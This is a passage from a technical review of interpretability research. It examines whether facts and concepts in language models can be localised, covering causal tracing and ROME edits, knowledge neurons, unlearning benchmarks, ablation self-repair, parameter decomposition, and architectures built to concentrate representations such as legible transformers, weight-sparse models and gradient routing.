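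Both sets of results can be true because one concerns averages and the other concerns individual facts. On average, middle layers have high tracing scores and edits there work well. But tracing placed many of the 652 facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, and editing layer 6 still worked for those.

This is possible because each layer adds to the residual stream. Suppose layers 16 to 20 together add 5 to the score for "Seattle". An edit at layer 6 that adds 12 to the score for "Paris" will change the answer, even if everything that produced "Seattle" is still there. Hase and colleagues summarise their hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had similarly conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact.

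A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can control an answer, but not that the answer was stored there. This weakens Meng and colleagues' use of editing to confirm where facts are stored, though it doesn't undermine their tracing results. Tracing also led them to the last token of the subject, which turned out to be the best position for edits. Hase and colleagues tested only short English prompts and two models, neither larger than GPT-J.

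### Knowledge neurons

Dai and colleagues had made a bolder claim in 2022, that a fact can be traced to between two and five MLP neurons. They called these knowledge neurons. To score a neuron with normal activation w̄, they calculated

α = w̄ ∫₀¹ (∂P(γw̄)/∂w) dγ

P(γw̄) is the probability of the right answer when the neuron's activation is set to a fraction γ of its normal value. The integral adds up the effect of raising the activation gradually from zero to that value. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, α equals P(w̄) − P(0), the drop in probability from ablating the neuron. The score can therefore miss redundant copies, as any single-neuron ablation can.

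*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same search to grammar, where the right answer is easier to define than for facts. In BERT, the search identified one neuron for "these" and "those" and another for "this" and "that". It found the plural neuron for every pairing of "these" or "those" with a noun. Ablating that neuron also made "both" and "several" less likely before plural nouns, although the search hadn't used those words.

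Ablating this apparent neuron for grammatical number had little effect on BERT's choices. It lowered accuracy by 2.0 to 5.2 percentage points on the four sets of sentence pairs that Niu and colleagues report in most detail. Editing knowledge neurons for facts succeeded 2% to 48% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. The plural neuron also affected "scattered", which can describe singular nouns ("scattered rioting") but occurs more often with plural ones. Niu and colleagues conclude that such neurons store patterns in how words occur together, and that these patterns don't amount to knowledge.

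The evidence supports the claim about a single neuron's limited control better than the claim about knowledge. A neuron that raises the probability of "several" before plural nouns carries some information about number, even if it also responds to word frequency. BERT may have other neurons that also carry information about number, as Llama seemed to have for gender.

Niu and colleagues also found failures in ROME that rephrased prompts hadn't revealed. After they changed Canada's capital to Rome in GPT-2 XL, the model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still described Rome as the capital of Italy. After an edit made it recommend a lawyer for a toothache, it still recommended a dentist for tooth pain. Another edit changed the verb after "the authors …" from "are" to "is", but didn't affect the verb after "the pilots".

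These failures follow from how ROME works. It attaches the new value to the key for "Canada", and a sentence that begins with "Rome" produces a different key. Meng and colleagues had warned that the reversed statement needs a second edit. So what people consider one fact about Canada and its capital is at least two associations in the weights, and either can change without the other. We would expect this if, as Tailcalled argues, a model has only partial traces of a thing. ROME can target each trace separately, though, so partial traces aren't necessarily hard to find.

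### Memorised text with a known location

These methods are hard to judge partly because nobody knows in advance where a normally trained model keeps a fact. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, avoided this problem by choosing the location themselves. They took 156 definitions of things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, and models whose training data came from before that year. For each definition, they picked a small random set of MLP neurons and trained only those neurons' outgoing weights until the model had memorised the sentence. They then measured what share of the chosen neurons each of five localisation methods found.

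A second benchmark used text that models had memorised in ordinary training. The researchers didn't know where this text was stored, so they switched off the neurons each method had identified for a passage and checked whether the model could still reproduce it. If the method works well, this should erase that passage and leave other memorised passages intact.

Both benchmarks ranked the five methods in the same order, which makes the ranking more credible. The best method, adapted from techniques for shrinking networks, learns which neurons to keep and which to switch off. Switching off the 0.5% of neurons it selected in Pythia-6.9B made the model forget an average of 57.7% of the tokens in the target passage.

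That is a strong effect, but 0.5% of this model's neurons is about 2,600, and switching them off also damaged the model's recall of other memorised passages. Some of the neurons may help the model recite text in general, and others may store parts of several passages. Chang and colleagues conclude that the methods are promising but don't isolate a single passage.

### Whether localisation helps a model forget

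Unlearning means trying to make a trained model forget something, such as a person's phone number, without retraining it from scratch. Many methods first look for the weights responsible and then change only those. Lee and colleagues questioned this strategy in 2025. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) reports that they showed that targeting the weights that localisation techniques select isn't what makes unlearning succeed. This extends Hase and colleagues' finding from editing to removal.

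This could mean that location doesn't matter for unlearning or that the techniques select the wrong weights. To find out, Boglioni and colleagues built models in which they knew the right weights. They trained versions of the open language model OLMo with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters to memorise personal details of 1,200 invented people, divided into six groups. Each group had its own random 5% of the eligible weights, with no overlap. When the training text concerned a person in one group, they set the gradient to zero for all weights outside that group's 5%. Training on ordinary text could change every weight.

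They then asked existing unlearning methods to remove the details of three groups and keep those of the other three. The methods did well when judged by the models' answers, but they were very imprecise in which weights they changed, and attacks could bring the deleted information back. When the researchers gave a simple gradient-based method the correct location of the details, it removed them thoroughly and withstood the attacks. Location therefore matters for unlearning, at least in these models, and poor localisation is a likely reason that targeting specific weights hasn't seemed to help.

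In these models, information can be spread out and still have exact boundaries. Each group's information is spread at random over weights in nearly all layers, so it isn't located in any neuron, head or block, but a list of those weights specifies exactly where it is. Such a list seems hard to find after training. Boglioni and colleagues trained a classifier to detect signs of the restricted training in the weights, and it did only slightly better than guessing (an F1 of 0.485 against 0.438). Ordinary training may not produce clear boundaries at all.

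*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) hypothesises that unlearning will be more robust if it changes the weights that look up a fact, rather than those that extract it later. Early in its processing, a model looks up facts about a subject and writes them into the residual stream. Later components extract the fact needed for the answer. Disabling this extraction would stop the usual answer, but the fact would still be in the stream, where an attacker could find another way to extract it.

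### Components that compensate for an ablation

Ablating a component can leave a model's output unchanged even when the component was important. One reason is that the model may contain redundant copies of what was removed. Another is self-repair, in which later components change their behaviour after the ablation and make up for part of the loss.

Kevin Wang and others came across this in 2022 while studying how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as the one about Alice, Bob and the snack. When they switched off the attention heads that copy the right name to the end of the sentence, other heads that had done little began to copy it. Thomas McGrath and others reported in 2023 that ablating one attention layer can cause a later one to compensate. They also found that late MLP blocks usually lower the score of the token the model ranks highest.

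That last behaviour alone can hide part of an ablation's effect. Suppose one head adds 4 to the score of "she", other components add 6, and a late MLP block then subtracts 40% of the total, leaving 10 − 4 = 6. Without the head, the total is 6 and the block subtracts only 2.4, leaving 3.6. The score has fallen by 2.4, although the head supplied 4. If the researcher holds the late block's output at −4, its value in the intact model, the score falls to 2, a drop equal to the head's full contribution of 4.

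The architecture also contributes to self-repair. Transformers rescale the residual stream before reading from it, so removing one contribution can make the remaining ones larger.

A null result from a single ordinary ablation therefore has at least three possible explanations: the component doesn't carry the concept, another component has a copy, or later components compensated. Holding later components fixed helps reveal compensation, and ablating suspected copies together helps reveal redundancy. Self-repair is less of a problem when an ablation does cause a drop, though the drop may understate how much the component contributed.

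### Skills that don't fit inside components

Removing a whole skill from a model is harder than removing a phone number. In 2025, Eric Michaud and colleagues tried to turn general models into smaller, specialised ones by pruning, or permanently removing, components. They found that skills often weren't fully confined to any set of components they could prune. Pruning enough to remove the unwanted skills may therefore damage the wanted one, while pruning less may leave some unwanted skills in place. Pruning could still produce better specialised models than distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one.

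The toy network for gender and number shows how this can happen. Pruning neuron 2 removes 64% of the gender signal, but it also removes 36% of the number signal and mixes some gender into what remains. Pruning neuron 1 has the same effect with gender and number swapped. Neither cut removes one concept cleanly, but removing the gender direction would.

Michaud's result is good evidence that skills don't correspond to components, but weaker evidence that skills have no compact location, because a different way of dividing the weights might separate the skills.

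### Writing the weights as a sum of parts

Lucius Bushnaq made that argument in his reply to tailcalled about the meaning of "one spot". Parameter decomposition, which he helped develop, is an attempt to find the better division. It looks for parts that add up to the model's weights, only a few of which are needed for any given input.

For example, suppose a layer receives the two activations of the toy network and multiplies them by

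W = [0.96, 0.28; −0.28, 0.96]

where the semicolon separates the rows. All four weights affect both gender and number. But W is also the sum of two parts:

P_gender = [0.48, 0.64; 0.36, 0.48]

P_number = [0.48, −0.36; −0.64, 0.48]

The adjective "female" has a gender but no number, so its activations are (0.6, 0.8). P_gender turns them into (0.8, 0.6), and P_number turns them into (0, 0). "Friend" is singular but has no gender, so it needs only P_number. Subtracting P_gender from W would remove gender and leave number unchanged.

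W can be split into two such parts in infinitely many ways. The reason to prefer this split comes from the inputs, not the weights, because with almost any other split, "female" and "friend" would each require both parts.

In 2025, Braun, Bushnaq and others introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which aims to split a model's weights into parts that add up to the original weights, are as simple as possible, and are needed as rarely as possible. For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate which parts matter, then trains those parts to reproduce the model's output without the others. It recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models, including one mechanism spread over more than one layer, but it needed a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings.

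Stochastic parameter decomposition, which followed later that year, made each part the product of one column and one row, like a ROME edit. A small network estimates how important each part is for an input, and training shrinks the unimportant parts by random amounts. If the output stays the same however much they shrink, the model didn't need them for that input. This method was more stable and worked on slightly larger, though still small, models. By April 2026, a further version had been applied to a language model with four layers.

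In September 2026, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tied the parts of a weight matrix to features in the activations. In their method, each part c has a row v_c that reads from the input x, a column u_c that writes to the output, and a switch g_c that is either 0 or 1:

ŷ = Σ g_c (v_c · x) u_c

One method splits a weight matrix into parts while training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to learn features of the residual stream. Each feature determines whether one part is active. Training requires the SAE to reconstruct the activations and the active parts to reconstruct the matrix's output. Earlier methods relied partly on changes in the model's final output, which give a less direct signal in a deep model.

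Cao and colleagues decomposed one matrix in each of GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B into between 24,576 and 36,864 parts, of which about 32 were active at each token. To check whether people could make sense of the parts, they gave a language model four texts that activated one part and a fifth that activated another, and asked it to pick the odd one out. To test how selectively they could change a chosen feature, they subtracted parts from the matrix and compared the effect with that of subtracting random parts.

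| Method | Odd one out: GPT-2 | Gemma | Qwen | Selectivity against random: GPT-2 | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 method | 68% | 62% | 57% | 3.1× | 2.7× | 6.7× |
| Simpler variant (transcoder) | 54% | 29% | 60% | 3.0× | 4.3× | 2.5× |
| April 2026 method | 37% | 20% | 22% | 0.9× | 0.5× | 0.9× |

Guessing would find the odd one out 20% of the time, so the April method's parts were close to meaningless in the two larger models. The simpler variant, which uses the same row to switch a part on and to read its input, did about as well as the new method on Qwen and made more selective edits on Gemma.

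The edits are much better than random but far from precise. For a single target feature in Qwen, the best method's raw selectivity score was 0.053, which means the target changed only about a twentieth as much as other features did.

The researchers also decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 parts. In the layer-7 MLP block, they found a part that reads features for news organisations such as NBC and Fox and feeds into another part that writes more general features about news. They recovered much of the mechanism that Wang and others had described for tracking names. In one of the mechanism's attention heads, removing a single pair of parts largely suppressed the attention pattern that the head contributes. Some parts were less specific than expected. One responded to any token that follows a name, although the researchers were looking for a signal specific to the token after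 "John".

This method gives up some of the original goal, because its parts are trained to reproduce the matrix's output on real text but not to add up to the original weights. A rare input could therefore depend on something the parts leave out. The parts also match the features partly because the method makes them share switches, though Cao and colleagues reduced this problem by testing the parts against a separately trained SAE. The Qwen results cover one matrix, a tiny portion of an 8-billion-parameter model, so they don't show that the method can explain a mechanism that spans many layers.

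### Concentrated in activations, scattered in weights

Several of these results fit the idea that a concept can be concentrated in the activations but spread across the weights. For gender, a single direction can control the pronoun, while each name has its own row in the embedding table. Similarly, for facts about places, much of the information passes through the last token of the subject, but edits in almost any layer can change the answer, and the model uses different weights when the sentence is reversed.

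How scattered a concept looks in the weights depends, though, on whether people count individual weights or the parts of a decomposition. The toy matrix has gender in all four of its weights, but in only one of its two parts. A ROME edit changes about 10 million weights but would count as a single part. Parameter decomposition therefore gives some support to Bushnaq's reply and weakens tailcalled's claim that there is no reason for the imprints of training to be concentrated anywhere in the weights. The support is modest because the evidence from larger models covers only a few matrices and the mechanisms in GPT-2 small are simple.

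With a better division of the model into parts, a few parts could carry out the rule that chooses a pronoun for every name, but no division can merge the separate entries that record which names are feminine. Regularities, such as names ending in "a" often being feminine, would make only some of those entries unnecessary.

A researcher could test this directly with the decomposition of GPT-2 small by finding the parts whose removal changes the pronoun after "Mary", doing the same for a hundred other names, and counting how many parts recur. If the idea is right, most of the parts in the later layers should be the same across names, while most of those in the early layers should differ.

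## Models trained to keep concepts in one place

Ordinary training rewards a language model only for its predictions, so if two ways of storing a concept predict equally well, training doesn't favor either one. Researchers can make it favor one by adding a penalty, forbidding most connections, or controlling which weights each example can change. Tailcalled conceded that future architectures might concentrate their representations, and several small models already do to some extent.

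### A transformer with readable units

Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, rebuilt the MLP block so that each unit performs a simple logical operation. From its input x, the block computes two lists of values:

A = σ(W_a x)

B = σ(W_b x)

The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Half the units output A × B ("A and B"), and the other half output A × (1 − B) ("A and not B"). The values that attention heads move have the same form. As a demonstration, Oskin set one unit's A to detect "king" and its B to detect "France", and the unit's output was zero unless the text contained both.

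Such a unit is readable only if A and B are usually close to 0 or 1. Oskin therefore added a penalty of v(1 − v) for each value v, which is zero at both ends of the range and highest in the middle. On its own, this penalty ruined the units. Its average for a value with mean μ is

average of v(1 − v) = μ(1 − μ) − variance

A value that is 1 on half of all tokens and 0 on the rest has a penalty of 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. A value stuck at 0 also has a penalty of 0, even though it carries no information. With this penalty alone, only 2% of the A and B values in the MLP blocks were both decisive and responsive to the input.

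A second penalty, on values that hardly vary, fixed most of the damage. Oskin also let each unit learn its own mixture of the logical operation and an ordinary nonlinear function. In this model, 78% of the A and B values in the MLP blocks and 50% of those in attention were decisive and responsive. The model predicted text about as well as a conventional one of the same size.

### Many copies or a shared code

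A concept may not have its own unit even when the units are readable. Removing any single "A and B" unit typically left the loss unchanged, but removing all of them raised it by 0.65 nats, which nearly doubles the perplexity (e^0.65 ≈ 1.9). The units could hold redundant copies of the same information or represent it jointly. Removing one unit at a time can't distinguish these possibilities, and in either case other parts of the model can compensate for the missing unit and hide its effect (self-repair).

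Oskin's test removes the units from one layer, then adds back an approximation of their combined output built from only r directions. If 100 units all compute gender, their combined output lies along one direction, so r = 1 restores all of it. If the units compute 100 independent things, the approximation needs about 100 directions.

Needing many directions doesn't prove that the code is distributed, because 100 units with one concept each would need just as many. The test therefore also has to check how closely any single unit follows each direction. Here are three possible blocks of four units:

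| What the units compute | Directions needed | Best unit's correlation with a concept |
|---|---|---|
| Four copies of gender | 1 | 1 |
| Four unrelated concepts, one per unit | 4 | 1 |
| Four unrelated concepts, each spread evenly over all units | 4 | 0.5 |

In the first of the model's 12 layers, four directions restored 95% of the loss, and single units correlated with them at above 0.9. Each operation had about 180 copies. In the tenth and eleventh layers, the approximation needed about 256 directions. Each important direction drew on 15 to 40 units, and the best single unit correlated with it at only 0.4 to 0.7. Oskin concludes that the early layers make many copies of each operation and the late layers use a distributed code.

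The conclusion about the early layers is more secure. The test seems to add directions in order of how much the activations vary along them, which is a poor guide to importance. Restoring the top direction in the eleventh layer recovered only 3.7% of the loss, although the top direction accounts for at least 74% of the variance in every layer. If a single important direction came 256th in this order, the test would need 256 directions to reach it. Such methods can also return mixtures of concepts that vary by similar amounts, so a block with one concept per unit might look distributed.

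Oskin also looked for five properties of tokens in the eleventh layer. Each detector's score is the chance that it gives a higher value to a token with the property than to one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. One unit detected line breaks perfectly. For capitalised words, the best single unit scored 0.75 and the best combination of all the units scored 0.82. The gap was similarly small for digits, punctuation and the starts of words.

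More abstract concepts had no such unit. One direction, which responds to clause and sentence boundaries and to words like "But" and "When", was spread over 21 units, and no single unit reproduced it. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Oskin labelled the token properties in advance but found the abstract concepts among the directions from the approximation. Labelling clause boundaries in advance too, then looking for the best single unit, would make the comparison fairer. Gender wasn't among the five properties, so it could have a single unit or be spread over many.

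### Removing the copies

In another experiment, Oskin penalised units for being active together, which reduced the average correlation between the A and B values from 0.51 to 0.016. Without the penalty, changing a concept meant editing a median of 562 units, which disturbed unrelated predictions. With the penalty, editing one unit was enough, and the side effects were roughly a hundred times smaller. Prediction quality stayed the same.

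This didn't make the concepts more compact by every measure. What a typical unit responds to took about 15 ingredients to describe instead of 2, because units could no longer share intermediate results. The share of decisive, responsive values in the MLP blocks also fell from 78% to 62%.

Editing one concept required changing very different numbers of units in two models that predicted equally well. This supports tailcalled's view that the usual training objective does little to concentrate concepts, at least in single units. It also shows that adding a small penalty can concentrate them. These results come from one training run per setting, and Oskin reports that training became unstable when more than about half the units in an MLP layer were purely logical.

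### Keeping attention within phrases

Diederich (2025), in *Progressive Localisation in Localist LLMs*, uses "localist" for models in which each concept has its own unit, but the experiments restrict something else. They discourage attention from moving information between different phrases. Diederich took GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, and trained it further on a single book. The program divided the text into phrases wherever the embeddings of neighbouring tokens differed sharply, and added a penalty for attention that crossed between phrases. The strength of the penalty in layer ℓ, counted from 0 to 11, was

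λ = (ℓ/11)^β

With β = 5, the penalty is 0.05 in layer 6 and 1 in layer 11, so it mainly affects the last layers. In the table below, fidelity is Diederich's measure of how closely attention follows the phrases.

| Penalty | Fidelity | Perplexity | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 7.57 | |
| β = 5 | 0.194 | 7.87 | 4.0% |
| β = 3 | 0.363 | 7.96 | 5.1% |
| β = 1 | 0.432 | 8.30 | 9.7% |
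| Equal in all layers | 0.509 | 9.27 | 22.4% |

Diederich also reports that a version which cut the text into blocks of five tokens, regardless of the words, had a perplexity of about 49.5, or 6.6 times that of the model in the first row.

Diederich recommends β = 5 because it harms the model least, but it also raises fidelity least. Compared with the equal penalty, it gives 19% of the gain in fidelity and does 18% of the harm. With β = 3, the model gets 63% of the gain with 23% of the harm, which looks like a better trade-off. Fidelity may itself be an unreliable measure. In one sentence that Diederich analysed, it was 0.62 in the first layer, which had no penalty, and 0.31 in the last, which had the full penalty.

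These numbers don't measure where the model stores a concept. Even if attention stayed within each phrase, gender could still be spread over every neuron at "Mary".

### Removing most of the connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) kept only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron can then read from only a few entries of the residual stream, which makes it hard for the model to spread a concept over many entries. Individual entries also gain a stable meaning, because rotating the stream would require many more connections.

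The OpenAI researchers trained these models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of neurons and other units that could do it with every other unit held at its average value. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary ("dense") models that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact made the model much worse at the task.

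The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. When the string ends, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which determines whether the closing mark is single or double.

The circuit for nested lists contains some redundancy. An attention head in layer 2 writes the nesting depth to one entry of the residual stream, and layer 3 writes a similar signal to the same entry. Deleting layer 3's contribution raised the loss on ordinary code by 0.004 nats. Replacing it with a rescaled version of layer 2's signal raised the loss by only 0.0007 nats, so layer 3 was mostly repeating layer 2. Substituting one signal for another tests for copies more directly than counting directions does, but the researcher has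 to know which two signals to compare.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can make sense of a substantial fraction of the individual nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers, far more than in dense models such as Pythia-70M.

Gao and colleagues estimate that their models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because today's chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers and gain little from scattered zeros. Even in these models, concepts in the harder tasks were often "smeared" over several units that also had other functions, though less than in dense models.

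### Sending chosen data to chosen weights

Gradient routing, like the method Boglioni and colleagues used for their invented people, lets the researcher pick the location in advance. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, block some of the gradients during training, depending on the example. In a simple version, the finished weights are

w_T = w₀ − η(m₁g₁ + m₂g₂ + … + m_Tg_T)

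This is the earlier sum of imprints, now with a mask m_t. The mask is a list with a 1 for each weight that example t may change and a 0 for every other weight.

Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 303 million parameters. Whenever the next token was "California", they let the gradient pass through only one entry of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. After training, adding a number to that entry made the model write about California. The entry also lined up with the output vectors for "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", even though the researchers had not restricted the gradient for those words. They take this as a sign that the entry had come to represent a broader concept, but the evidence is weak because related place names tend to have similar output vectors in any language model.

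Routing can be imprecise, as a larger test on a model with 700 million parameters shows. The test routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "DNA", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers, then deleted those neurons. The loss rose by 1.69 on texts about hazardous biology, but by 1.94 on ordinary web text. A little more training on web text, followed by two biology examples, reversed most of both increases, leaving 0.18 for biology and 0.03 for web text. So the neurons held something specific to biology, but the model also depended on them for ordinary text.

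Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reduced that dependence in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in every layer for biology. Biology articles could change only the reserved weights. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched off the reserved weights during training so that the model learned to work without them. The remaining articles could change all the weights.

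After training, the researchers deleted the reserved parts. The model became worse at predicting biology articles than models that had never trained on them, which had probably learned some biology from articles on other subjects. Relearning the subject took 92 million tokens of biology text, compared with 13 million for a model that had gone through a standard unlearning method. Performance on general topics was only slightly reduced, matching that of an ordinary model trained with about 5% less computation.

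The most relevant result for tailcalled's argument concerns data without a mask. Cloud and colleagues had proposed that routing some examples creates useful features in the chosen place, and that the model then uses these features for similar examples, which reduces the pressure to learn them elsewhere. They call this absorption. To test it, Shilov and colleagues trained a model on English and Spanish stories and routed the Spanish ones. When they turned all masks off, Spanish text still produced gradients mainly for the reserved weights. In another run, they left 144 million tokens of Spanish unmasked. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model performed about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of that amount.

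In absorption, new examples mostly change the weights that already handle similar ones, so what the model learns from them tends to collect in the same place. Something like this could also happen in ordinary training, but these experiments don't show that it does, because the masks created the first cluster.

### From built-in locations to ordinary models

If a researcher chooses where a concept goes, finding it there doesn't show where it would be in a model trained normally. Suppose someone deleted the biology weights from the Wikipedia model, and it still used "she" correctly but could no longer identify which sex produces eggs. This would show that the two kinds of knowledge can be kept apart, but it wouldn't answer the anisogamy challenge, because the masks had already separated biology from other subjects.

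Gao and colleagues have some evidence linking their models to dense ones. One of their models has a circuit for nested lists that averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Two brackets among 10 tokens average 0.2, but two among 100 average only 0.02, so the model should lose track of the nesting in long lists. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. The shared weakness suggests that the models use the same method, although different methods can fail on the same inputs.

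They also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with simple maps that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model switched from double marks to single ones. A similar change to a signal for whether a line should end in a colon had a weaker effect. The translated change is a direction in the dense model, so this is evidence that dense models have usable directions for such concepts, but not that they keep each concept in a single unit.

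These models are all small. Oskin's has 125 million parameters, and the largest one trained with routing has 700 million. Even Llama-3.1-8B is 64 times the size of Oskin's. Hendrycks and Hiscott say the weights of leading models take up terabytes. One terabyte holds 500 billion weights at two bytes each, which is 4,000 times as many as Oskin's model has and about 700 times as many as the largest routed model has.

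It is unclear how well the methods would work at that scale. In Shilov and colleagues' tests, a smaller share of the unmasked Spanish leaked into the other weights as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. This is encouraging, but the range of sizes is narrow. Gao and colleagues found that widening their sparse models improved both the predictions and the circuits, but they have not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They consider sparse versions of the most capable models infeasible, and hope instead to build a series of sparse models up to the ability of GPT-3, a model from 2020.
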